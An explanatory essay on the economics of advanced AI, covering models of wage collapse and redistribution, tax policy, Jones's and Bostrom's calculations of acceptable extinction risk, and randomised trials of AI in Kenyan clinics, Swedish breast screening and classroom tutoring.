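An economy can grow fast while most of its people become poorer. Suppose that AI doubles output, but wages shrink from 60% of output to 20%. For every 100 units the economy used to produce, wages fall from 60 to 40 while income from capital rises from 40 to 160. People who live only on their wages lose a third of their income. What most people gain from AI therefore depends on how much their work still earns and whether they get a share of the income from capital.

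In a 2019 essay, the economist Betsey Stevenson split the worry about robots and jobs into two questions: whether society can find a stable and fair distribution of income, and whether people can find fulfilling ways to spend their time. A society could succeed at one and fail at the other, and models of wages and taxes help only with the question of income.

### What human work would earn

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. They divide all work into tiny tasks, some of which take a machine far more computing power than others. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. This makes the economy more productive, which tends to raise wages, but it also crowds workers into the remaining tasks. Investment helps workers because adding machines makes human labour relatively scarcer.

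If *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the stock of capital and *L* the amount of labour, labour stays scarce as long as

*K/L > a/(1 − a).*

Below that level there are too many workers for the human-only tasks, and some have to do work that machines can also do. Nobody will pay them more than a machine costs. Since workers in the model are interchangeable, every wage drops to the cost of a machine.

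The simulations start with machines able to do 61% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. Without further investment, wages would collapse once machines could do 82% of tasks. Keeping wages up takes 19 units of capital per unit of labour when machines can do 95% of tasks, and 99 units when they can do 99%. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the collapse takes the wage from about 1.4 to 0.5, a fall of almost two-thirds.

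| Scenario | How fast machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

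In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. In the last scenario, wages recover after nine years because investment catches up with automation and makes labour scarce again. That is a long wait, especially for someone who was 55 at the start.

If machines can never do some tasks, long-run wages depend on the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, faster automation raises wage growth until that share reaches 9%. Beyond 9% wages grow more slowly, and above 18% they collapse. Jones and Tonetti's slow and fast scenarios start at 1.7% and 4%, well below the 9% peak. But Korinek and Suh assume that capital produces half its own value every year, before wear and tear. If it produced a quarter, the same formulas would put the peak at 2.75% and the collapse at 5.5%, so the 4% scenario would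 be past the peak and much closer to collapse.

Korinek and Suh add that scarce land or minerals could hold back growth and push wages down further, whereas automated research could raise both growth and wages. Society might also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, even when machines could do them. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, makes a similar point about a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for human involvement. How many people this sector could employ depends on how much more customers will pay for a human when a machine does the job equally well.

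In his 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed*, Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy must expand to grow, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. As computing power expands, computers take over all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages then approach the value of the computing power needed to replace workers, because a worker's only contribution is to free that computing power for other uses.

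That wage could be higher or lower than today's. It would be highest for work that people find easy but that takes an enormous amount of computing to imitate. Even if wages are comfortable, labour's share of income would be only about 0.1% if one processor can replace one worker and the economy has 1,000 processors per worker. Weak links shift spending towards human work only while machines can't do some of the work.

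Neither result means that people must become poor. In Korinek and Suh's main model, one typical household does all the work and owns all the capital, so it gets much richer while its wage collapses. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital, and proposals for sharing the gains try to make up for that.

### Ways to share the gains

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies for managing disruption from AGI on four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. These criteria can conflict. For example, a generous monthly payment does well on welfare but leaves people dependent on whoever pays it. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, describes its essays as conversation starters, not Google's official view.

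A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy with no paid work. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. An automated multi-agent system made the assessments, so the ranking is considerably weaker evidence than a trial with real households would be.

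Under a negative income tax, the government pays people with low incomes instead of taxing them. With a guarantee of $15,000 and a phase-out rate of 40%, someone who earns nothing gets $15,000, someone who earns $20,000 gets $7,000, and the payment reaches zero at $37,500. This policy might cause the least regret because it costs little if most people keep their jobs, and payments rise without a new law if wages collapse. In that case, the scheme gradually turns into a basic income for everyone who lacks capital.

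The other main options are to give people equal cash payments, services, or ownership of capital. The table's definitions of the services and capital options follow Epoch AI, and its last column gives what is probably the most serious objection to each option.

| Option | What people get | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax | A top-up that shrinks as earnings rise | It costs most when revenue from wages is falling |
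| Universal basic income | The same cash payment for everyone | A later government can cut it, and people without jobs can't strike in protest |
| Universal basic services | Free services that cover all basic needs, including food and housing | Officials decide what people need |
| Universal basic capital | Shares, with the dividends as income | The shares may miss the firms that gain most, and people may sell them too early |
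| Sovereign wealth fund | A claim, through the state, on the returns from public assets | Whoever controls the government controls much of the economy |
| Slower automation | Higher wages for longer | Society gives up a growing part of its output, and rival countries may not slow down |

Companies could also promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, an idea known as the windfall clause. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* objects to proposals, like this one and basic income, that rely entirely on redistributing wealth after it has accumulated. Giving people capital early avoids part of that problem, since they would own shares before the firms became so valuable, but someone still has to pay for them.

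Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes stronger measures as unemployment rises. In its 10% scenario, the priority is larger unemployment insurance. For unprecedented unemployment, Amodei considers basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing, but is less certain about the right answers. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek likewise concludes that policy has to adapt as events unfold, because his wage scenarios differ so widely. This sounds sensible, but a slow legislature could easily respond too late to a collapse that takes three years.

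### Who pays when wages shrink

Nearly all these options need tax revenue, and most governments get much of theirs from wages. RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026) says that wages provide about two-thirds of US federal revenue, and cites estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15% of working hours over 10 to 15 years. The workers most at risk also pay the most tax. According to RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, the top tenth of earners contribute about a third of all federal revenue through income tax. If one in ten of them lost all their income, the government would lose about 3% of its revenue while spending more on unemployment benefits.

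Where the lost wages go depends on what AI firms charge. If the firms have a monopoly, the wages become profits, which a government can tax. If competition pushes the price of AI down, customers gain instead, and there is less profit to tax.

In a 2025 paper on public finance in the age of AI, Anton Korinek and Benjamin Lockwood recommend different taxes for two stages. In the first, when AI is displacing workers but people still account for most consumption, governments can rely mainly on taxing consumption. RAND's list of options includes a federal consumption tax, along with higher taxes on capital gains and a possible wealth tax. Consumption taxes usually take a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people, who save more, so the government would have to return some of the money to the poor.

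In Korinek and Lockwood's later stage, AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of it to build more chips and power stations. People then consume too small a share of the economy's output for a consumption tax to be enough, so governments have to tax the AI systems. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a living stock, such as fish, where the best rate depends on how much people discount the future. Suppose the stock grows by 20% a year if left alone and people discount the future by 4% a year. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, the best plan is to take 4% of the stock each year, which leaves it growing at 16%. Taking 18% would yield 4.5 times as much at first, but less after about 11 years.

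A heavy tax on capital in the early years could backfire, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model depend on investment keeping pace with automation. If the tax discourages investment, wages may collapse sooner. A tax on land or monopoly profits wouldn't have the same effect, since taxing land doesn't reduce its supply.

Governments can't tax firms they have no power over, which is a serious problem for poor countries without AI companies. An American basic income would pay nothing to a family in Malawi. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which combines findings from 26 crisis games played by officials, executives and policy experts, recommends international coordination on AI taxes so that capital doesn't move elsewhere. It also recommends that lawmakers authorise emergency payments in advance, to start when job losses pass a set level. The two-hour games can't show what would happen in a real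 crisis, but players in nearly every one expected jobs to disappear faster than retraining and unemployment systems could respond.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, co-author of the weak-link simulations, asked in a 2024 paper, *The AI Dilemma*, how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. To compare the two, he needs a common measure of the value of consumption and of being alive. He uses the utility function

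*u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),*

where *c* is annual consumption, with the current level set at 1, and death counts as zero. The constant *ū* makes life worth living even at modest incomes. The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes *ū + ln c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

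Economists can estimate *ū* from how much money people accept for taking small risks of death, for instance in dangerous jobs. Jones sets the value of a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. He then supposes that AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* of 10% a year, but brings a risk δ of 1% a year that everyone dies. Society can stop after *T* years and keep what it has gained. It chooses *T* to maximise

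*e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).*

The best moment to stop is when

*u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g/δ = 10.*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from another purchase. They should stop when it reaches 10.

When γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which gives 6 at today's consumption. The left side of the condition becomes 7*c* − 1, which equals 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10% growth, consumption reaches that level after four and a half years. The same steps give the other rows.

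| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

The acceptable risk falls so sharply because higher consumption can raise utility only so far. With γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption is worth only a sixth more than life today. Nobody with those preferences should take a one-off risk above 14% for it. With γ = 1, utility has no upper limit, so a large enough increase in consumption justifies almost any risk. Economists often use values around 2, which makes the rows with lower acceptable risk more relevant, but few people have had to decide what a fiftyfold increase in income would be worth to them.

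The result also depends on the assumed risk. If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio *g*/δ would be 5, below the starting value of 6, and the best choice for every γ in the table would be never to start.

Longer lives change the answer because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. In the earlier case of a single gamble with γ = 2 and infinite consumption as the prize, the acceptable risk rises from 14% to 57% if the prize also doubles everyone's remaining life. The rise is smaller with discounting. If people discount future years by 1% a year and annual mortality falls from 1% to 0.5%, the limit is about 36%. On these assumptions, a medical breakthrough justifies far more risk than any amount of additional wealth, which makes Amodei's uncertain prediction about the human lifespan unusually important.

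### When to build superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning much further in his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance. If people permanently kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Someone with 40 years left who cared only about expected years of life would then accept up to a 97% risk of death.

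Timing also matters, because waiting may make the technology safer. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If surviving until superintelligence arrives is worth vastly more than the years before it, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by more than 0.6 percentage points (0.75% of the 80% chance of success). Early safety research might easily reduce the risk by more than that, but later reductions will probably be smaller. Bostrom's fuller models account for discounting, quality of life and differences between people. For many parameter settings, the best policy in these models is to move quickly until the system could be built, then pause briefly before full use, when safety work is most productive.

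The 97% figure depends heavily on the expected gain in lifespan. Genewein and colleagues caution that even superintelligence might not cure ageing. If there were only a one in ten chance of 1,400-year lives, and lifespans otherwise stayed the same, the acceptable risk would still be 77%. Some readers will take this as proof of how much is at stake, while others will reasonably distrust a method in which a small chance of a very long life outweighs nearly everything else.

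Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who also counts future generations will reach a very different answer, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay of a few decades would barely affect them. Bostrom made this argument himself in 2003, calculating that, for a utilitarian who values all future lives, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two papers are consistent because they start from different views of whose interests count. But a government that adopted the more recent paper's view would be making a moral decision that the calculation can't justify.

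Consent is a separate problem. A surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed to the risk, whereas a company that builds superintelligence exposes eight billion people to risk without asking most of them. Some would rather have 40 certain years of life than a gamble on 1,400. A defender of speed can reply that delay also imposes death, without consent, on patients who would have taken the gamble. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats delay as harmless, but it doesn't give a private company the authority to decide for both groups.

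### The case for going slowly

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion without assuming any risk of extinction. As Ruan summarises their 2024 paper, when a technology's harms are uncertain and fall partly on people who didn't cause them, it may be best to adopt it slowly at first and faster as people learn that it is safe. Starting slowly gives society time to learn about the dangers before whole industries depend on the technology and it becomes hard to abandon.

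Suppose a new technology would earn $10 billion a year for ten years but has a 20% chance of doing $200 billion of irreversible damage. Adopting it at once is worth $100 billion minus an expected $40 billion, or $60 billion. If society instead waits a year, finds out whether the technology is harmful, and adopts it only if it is safe, the expected value is 80% of $90 billion, or $72 billion. Waiting is better, even though adopting at once also has a positive expected value.

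But for a firm that would have to pay only a quarter of the damage, adopting at once is worth $90 billion and waiting is worth $80 billion, because the firm would go ahead even after learning of the harm. Firms left to themselves therefore adopt too early. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly.

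Their argument is strongest for harms that appear in use and that society can survive, such as fraud or failures in banking software. People learn about these harms by using AI in some industries while holding it back from others, and they would learn much less under a complete ban. The argument applies less well to the extinction risk in Jones's model. A laboratory might cause extinction while building or testing a system, before any industry has adopted it, and nobody would be left to learn from the disaster.

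### Is output the right measure?

All these calculations count extra consumption as a benefit, even if a small one. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reject higher consumption as a goal for rich countries. They belong to the post-growth school, which wants economies to aim for wellbeing, equity and a stable environment rather than rising GDP. They argue that AI is unlikely to serve human values if the economy that produces it doesn't, which they call the "economic alignment problem". They would treat AI as a commons, favour tools over autonomous agents, and cap the total use of resources.

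Critics of growth typically argue that economic activity uses energy and materials, that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, and that growth in rich countries is slowing anyway. If AI caused explosive growth, the third argument would no longer apply, but the first would become far more pressing. Efficiency alone may not help, because people respond to a more efficient process by producing and consuming more, which is known as the rebound effect. In Korinek and Suh's 18% growth scenario, resource use per unit of output would have to fall by about 15% every year to keep total resource use constant.

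O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that building AGI in a growth-oriented economy would train it to pursue exponential growth as a goal. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the aims of an economy don't automatically become the objectives of a model trained inside it. They are more convincing when they argue that competition rewards speed and profit, even where these conflict with safety.

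Growth economists would probably reply that output can grow without a matching rise in material use. A cure for dementia, for example, adds to GDP and may use very few materials. Governments can also cap emissions or mining and let the economy grow within the limit, so an economist could accept one of the main post-growth policies without giving up growth. On income and wellbeing, they could point to a 2013 study in which Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found no income above which life satisfaction stopped rising. Satisfaction rose roughly with the logarithm of income. If that holds, an extra dollar raises satisfaction 50 times as much for someone who lives on $2,000 a year as for someone on $100,000, which supports both growth in poor countries and sharing the gains in rich ones.

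Economists already have broader measures of welfare than GDP. In 2016, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow combined consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy into a single figure for each country. This figure tracked GDP per person closely, but it put Western Europe much nearer to the United States than income alone does, partly because Europeans live longer and work less. On this view, GDP is a useful guide to welfare but should be supplemented with what it leaves out.

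Ruan doubts that any single figure is enough. Her 2026 proposal, Flourishing Value Theory, measures an AI system by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. It treats health, agency, security, relationships and meaning separately, along with institutions, distribution and the environment. Below certain critical thresholds, a gain in one can't make up for a loss in another. For example, a system that made everyone richer and healthier would still fail if it left people with no real say over their own lives.

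An economist would answer that someone has to trade these things off anyway. A city that can pay for either a clinic or a youth centre puts a relative value on health and relationships whichever it chooses, and a common unit makes that value explicit. Ruan deliberately offers no formula and leaves measurement for later work, so two people could apply her theory to the same AI system and reach opposite verdicts. Someone also has to set the thresholds, and a demanding threshold could block a technology that most people want.

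Her objection to relying on people's choices is harder to dismiss. Economists infer what things are worth from what people pay for them or give up to get them, but an AI system can shape the wants it satisfies. Something like this has already happened with social media. In an experiment that Hunt Allcott and colleagues published in 2020, Facebook users typically asked for about $100 to give up their accounts for four weeks. Those who did so reported being slightly happier afterwards, which suggests that Facebook had been making them a little worse off even though they valued it. Researchers could run the same test on an AI companion or adviser before counting what its users pay as a benefit.

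## Trials and field data on present systems

Growth and welfare models depend on assumptions about how much AI helps with a task. Researchers have measured this for existing tools in clinics, schools, software projects and laboratories.

The most trustworthy measurements come from randomised trials, which assign the AI tool by chance. Apart from the tool, the two groups should then differ only by luck, and the group without AI serves as the baseline. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how much chance could have affected the result. In observational studies, people choose whether to use the tool, so scientists who take up AI may already be more ambitious or better funded than colleagues who don't. Statisticians can correct only for the differences they can measure.

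### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, mostly in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Its clinical officers have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and they deal with everything from coughs to high blood pressure. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model during the visit. The officer then sees a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, or a red pop-up for something dangerous. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

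*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors then read the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. The table shows how much less often the doctors found errors in the AI group, after a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool.

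| Type of error | Reduction with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22 to 41% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1 to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7 to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7 to 18% |

The published figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and 50% with it. This is a useful improvement, but many errors remain.

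The doctors who checked for errors saw only the notes, so a clinician who wrote down more of what she did could look better without treating anyone differently. Two doctors who read the same notes agreed only modestly on whether the notes contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain that difference, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

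Treatment errors fell by only 4% in the tool's first month (with an uncertainty range from a 3% rise to an 11% fall), when clinicians often ignored its alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiasts at each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert dropped to 20%, while it would have stayed at 40% in the other group. The 13% reduction in treatment errors therefore reflects both the software and the management campaign.

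In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) designed a trial to answer the more important question of whether patients recover. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

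After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the two groups of clinicians were spread differently across clinics. One large clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI patients but only 9% of the others. The adjustment is legitimate, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment needs more support than this. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

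Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so by a rough calculation the trial could reliably have detected only a fall in failures of about 40% or more. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions.

Agweyu and colleagues found better notes when clinicians had AI. The odds that expert reviewers judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher (25 to 134%). But antibiotic prescribing for fever, new diagnoses of high blood pressure and referrals of malnourished children showed no clear difference. The reviewers rated the advice in 92% of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, and in 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases, and the reviewers thought the decision to follow it or not was justified in just 28%.

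The model cost about $0.04 per patient. Antibiotic spending was $0.15 per patient lower in the AI group ($0.04 to $0.25), although the researchers had not planned that comparison and did not count the full cost of running the system.

WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer named Njeri, who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and credits AI Consult with making her refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Such a case matters enormously to one family but is too rare to change a 14-day average. People are also more likely to remember and retell it than the thousands of visits in which the tool made no difference.

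### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which scans need a second reader. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

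*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomised in 2021 and 2022. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 cases against 93. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

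The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was less than 20% worse. The confidence interval's upper limit was 18% worse, so the system narrowly passed. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. AusDoc nevertheless reported in its headline that AI cuts them by 12%, and ecancer reported a 12% reduction in breast cancer diagnoses in the years after screening.

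Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers than screening without it and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women both with and without AI.

The two sensitivities and the interval cancer counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or about 76 more with AI. Yet only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the AI group over the following two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have surfaced later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those exposes women to surgery or radiotherapy without benefit. Only longer follow-up can show how many there are of each. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers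 (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report those counts descriptively, without a statistical test.

The reduction in workload is much more certain. A country short of radiologists could screen the same number of women with a little over half the reading, and the trial is good evidence that few additional cancers would be missed.

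### Tutoring in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of an after-school English course at nine state schools in Benin City. Just over half the eligible pupils, who were typically 15, asked to join. A lottery gave 657 of them a place and left 671 without one. Pupils worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The course had twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in June and July 2024. Teachers provided opening prompts that told the chatbot to tutor and not just give answers, and walked around the room to keep everyone on task.

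Pupils with a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English (interval about 0.10 to 0.37). A standard deviation measures the spread of pupils' scores, and a gain of this size would move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The median gain in education trials in poorer countries is 0.10. De Simone and colleagues also report a total gain of 0.31, but that test included questions about AI and digital skills, which the course had introduced to only one group. More reassuringly, pupils on the course scored 0.21 higher on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's material.

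Only 64% of pupils in the AI group and 50% of the others took the final test, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. The researchers calculated how much this could have distorted the result and still found a benefit. One school supplied a third of the pupils, and without it the total gain falls from 0.31 to 0.16 and is no longer clearly different from zero. *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025) records that a World Bank team reproduced the calculations in December 2025. That rules out some arithmetic mistakes but not bias from the missing pupils.

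The comparison group had only ordinary lessons. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the chatbot, 18 extra hours of English, time at a computer and a teacher's supervision. It doesn't show whether the pupils would have learned as much from 18 hours with a good workbook.

De Simone and colleagues equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of normal schooling. This implies that a normal year adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the comparison reflects how little pupils usually learn as much as how well the chatbot taught them. The researchers also project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year of the programme, but this assumes that the last session helps as much as the first, which six weeks of data can't support.

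Pupils with better earlier marks and those from better-off homes gained more. For some pupils from poorer homes, the course was among their first experiences of using a computer. Free software can therefore widen the gaps between pupils even if it helps all of them, unless schools teach basic computer skills first.

### Better practice, worse exams

A trial in Turkey tested how well pupils did in mathematics without a chatbot after practising with one. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes the trial, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, teachers reviewed a topic, pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat a short exam without books or laptops. Each class was assigned to practise with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a version with safeguards,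 or only notes and a textbook. The version with safeguards gave hints instead of answers, and its instructions included the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

The 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Plain chatbot | 0.14 higher | 0.05 lower |
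| Chatbot with safeguards | 0.36 higher | no clear difference |

The plain chatbot improved practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, though the interval for the loss is wide, from roughly 3 to 30%. Pupils who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the safeguarded one wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Surveys that ask pupils whether AI helps them learn are therefore poor evidence that it does.

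The most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?", and its answers were correct only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues tested whether the wrong answers explained the poor exam results by matching each exam question to a similar practice problem. They concluded that most of the harm came from pupils copying answers without working anything out.

The exam came straight after practice, so the trial doesn't show that pupils lose skills over months or years. It also doesn't show that the safeguarded chatbot teaches better than a textbook, because pupils who used it did much better in practice but no better in the exam.

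In a trial from 2026, Angel Chung, a doctoral student at the Wharton School, and her colleagues gave more than 700 pupils at ten schools in Taipei a five-month course in the programming language Python. According to AEI, all of them had the same lectures and the same chatbot. For half, an algorithm chose each practice problem to suit the pupil, while the rest worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The pupils with tailored problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the final exam. The Hechinger Report notes that every pupil had volunteered, and that beginners and pupils from less elite schools seemed to benefit most, the reverse of the pattern in Nigeria.

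Press reports equated the gain with six to nine months of schooling. Chung told the Star-Telegram that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate", and no journal had yet reviewed the draft. Because both groups had the chatbot, the trial shows the value of well-chosen problems but cannot show whether the chatbot itself helped.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison than the Nigerian trial. More than 6,000 pupils in an American school district practised mathematics with the same software, and a randomly chosen group also got help from AI. The paper reports that pupils with AI worked more slowly and tried fewer questions, but answered a larger share of them correctly. Rushing through the work with copied answers would suggest the opposite pattern, with pupils working faster. But more accurate practice doesn't always mean more learning,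 as the Turkish pupils' results had already shown.

### Protein structures, papers and narrower questions

Randomised trials of AI in science are rare, so most of the evidence is observational. DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known case. Its public database has held more than 200 million predicted protein structures since 2022, when scientists had determined only about 200,000 by experiment.

The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, reported in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures than similar scientists who didn't. A predicted shape helps a laboratory interpret its measurements, although a good prediction could also make an experiment unnecessary. The group also found that research linked to AlphaFold was about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles.

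Busy, well-equipped laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold first, and matching them with similar laboratories can't entirely remove that bias. Predicting a protein's structure is also an early step towards a medicine, and many steps remain after it, as the slow record of AI-designed drugs in late trials shows. Other scientists can check AlphaFold's predictions against experiments, so its scientific contribution is unusually well supported, but the size of its effect on patients is unknown.

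In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and applied it to 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became leaders of research teams 1.4 years earlier.

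The same data show a drawback for science as a whole. AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and later papers that cited the same AI-assisted work cited one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws people towards questions with plenty of data, where it works best.

The threefold figure is not a reliable estimate of AI's effect on a given scientist, because productive people in fast-growing fields tend to adopt new methods early, and large laboratories can afford them. The narrowing is easier to believe because it has a plausible mechanism, but it is small, at 4.6%, and its size depends on how one measures the distance between topics. Much of the data also predates chatbots. If the narrowing continues, it would weaken Amodei's argument about discovery, because scientists who crowd into data-rich fields will study fewer obscure topics like the one in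 bacterial biology that led to CRISPR. An AI that could run its own experiments might avoid this problem by collecting the missing data.

### More code without more downloads

Software is a useful test because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed public records. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who compared how much code developers write with how much software they release. Coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

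Weak links are one possible explanation. Suppose that AI makes coding 2.8 times faster but doesn't speed up the other parts of a release, such as deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. If coding used to take 36% of the time spent on a release, the number of releases would rise by 30%, as observed. Other explanations fit too. AI may encourage people to write longer code than they need, to start projects that they never finish, or to rewrite old code without releasing anything new.

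The downloads matter most for society, because a program that nobody else wants has almost no value to anyone but its author, and people have limited time to try new ones. But downloads leave out software that people write for themselves or their own company, which is much easier to write with AI. The figures also don't measure whether existing products became more reliable. Even so, a study that counted only lines of code would have overstated the benefit many times over.

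### What outsiders have checked

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, both of which mathematicians have studied for generations.

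Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Anyone can run the check, which makes it much stronger evidence than the company's word. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, because a perfect proof of a subtly different theorem is worth much less. They also have to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs may contain errors. Outside mathematicians could have read only a small part of the release in its first days, so it was not yet clear how many of the 722 manuscripts contained discoveries.

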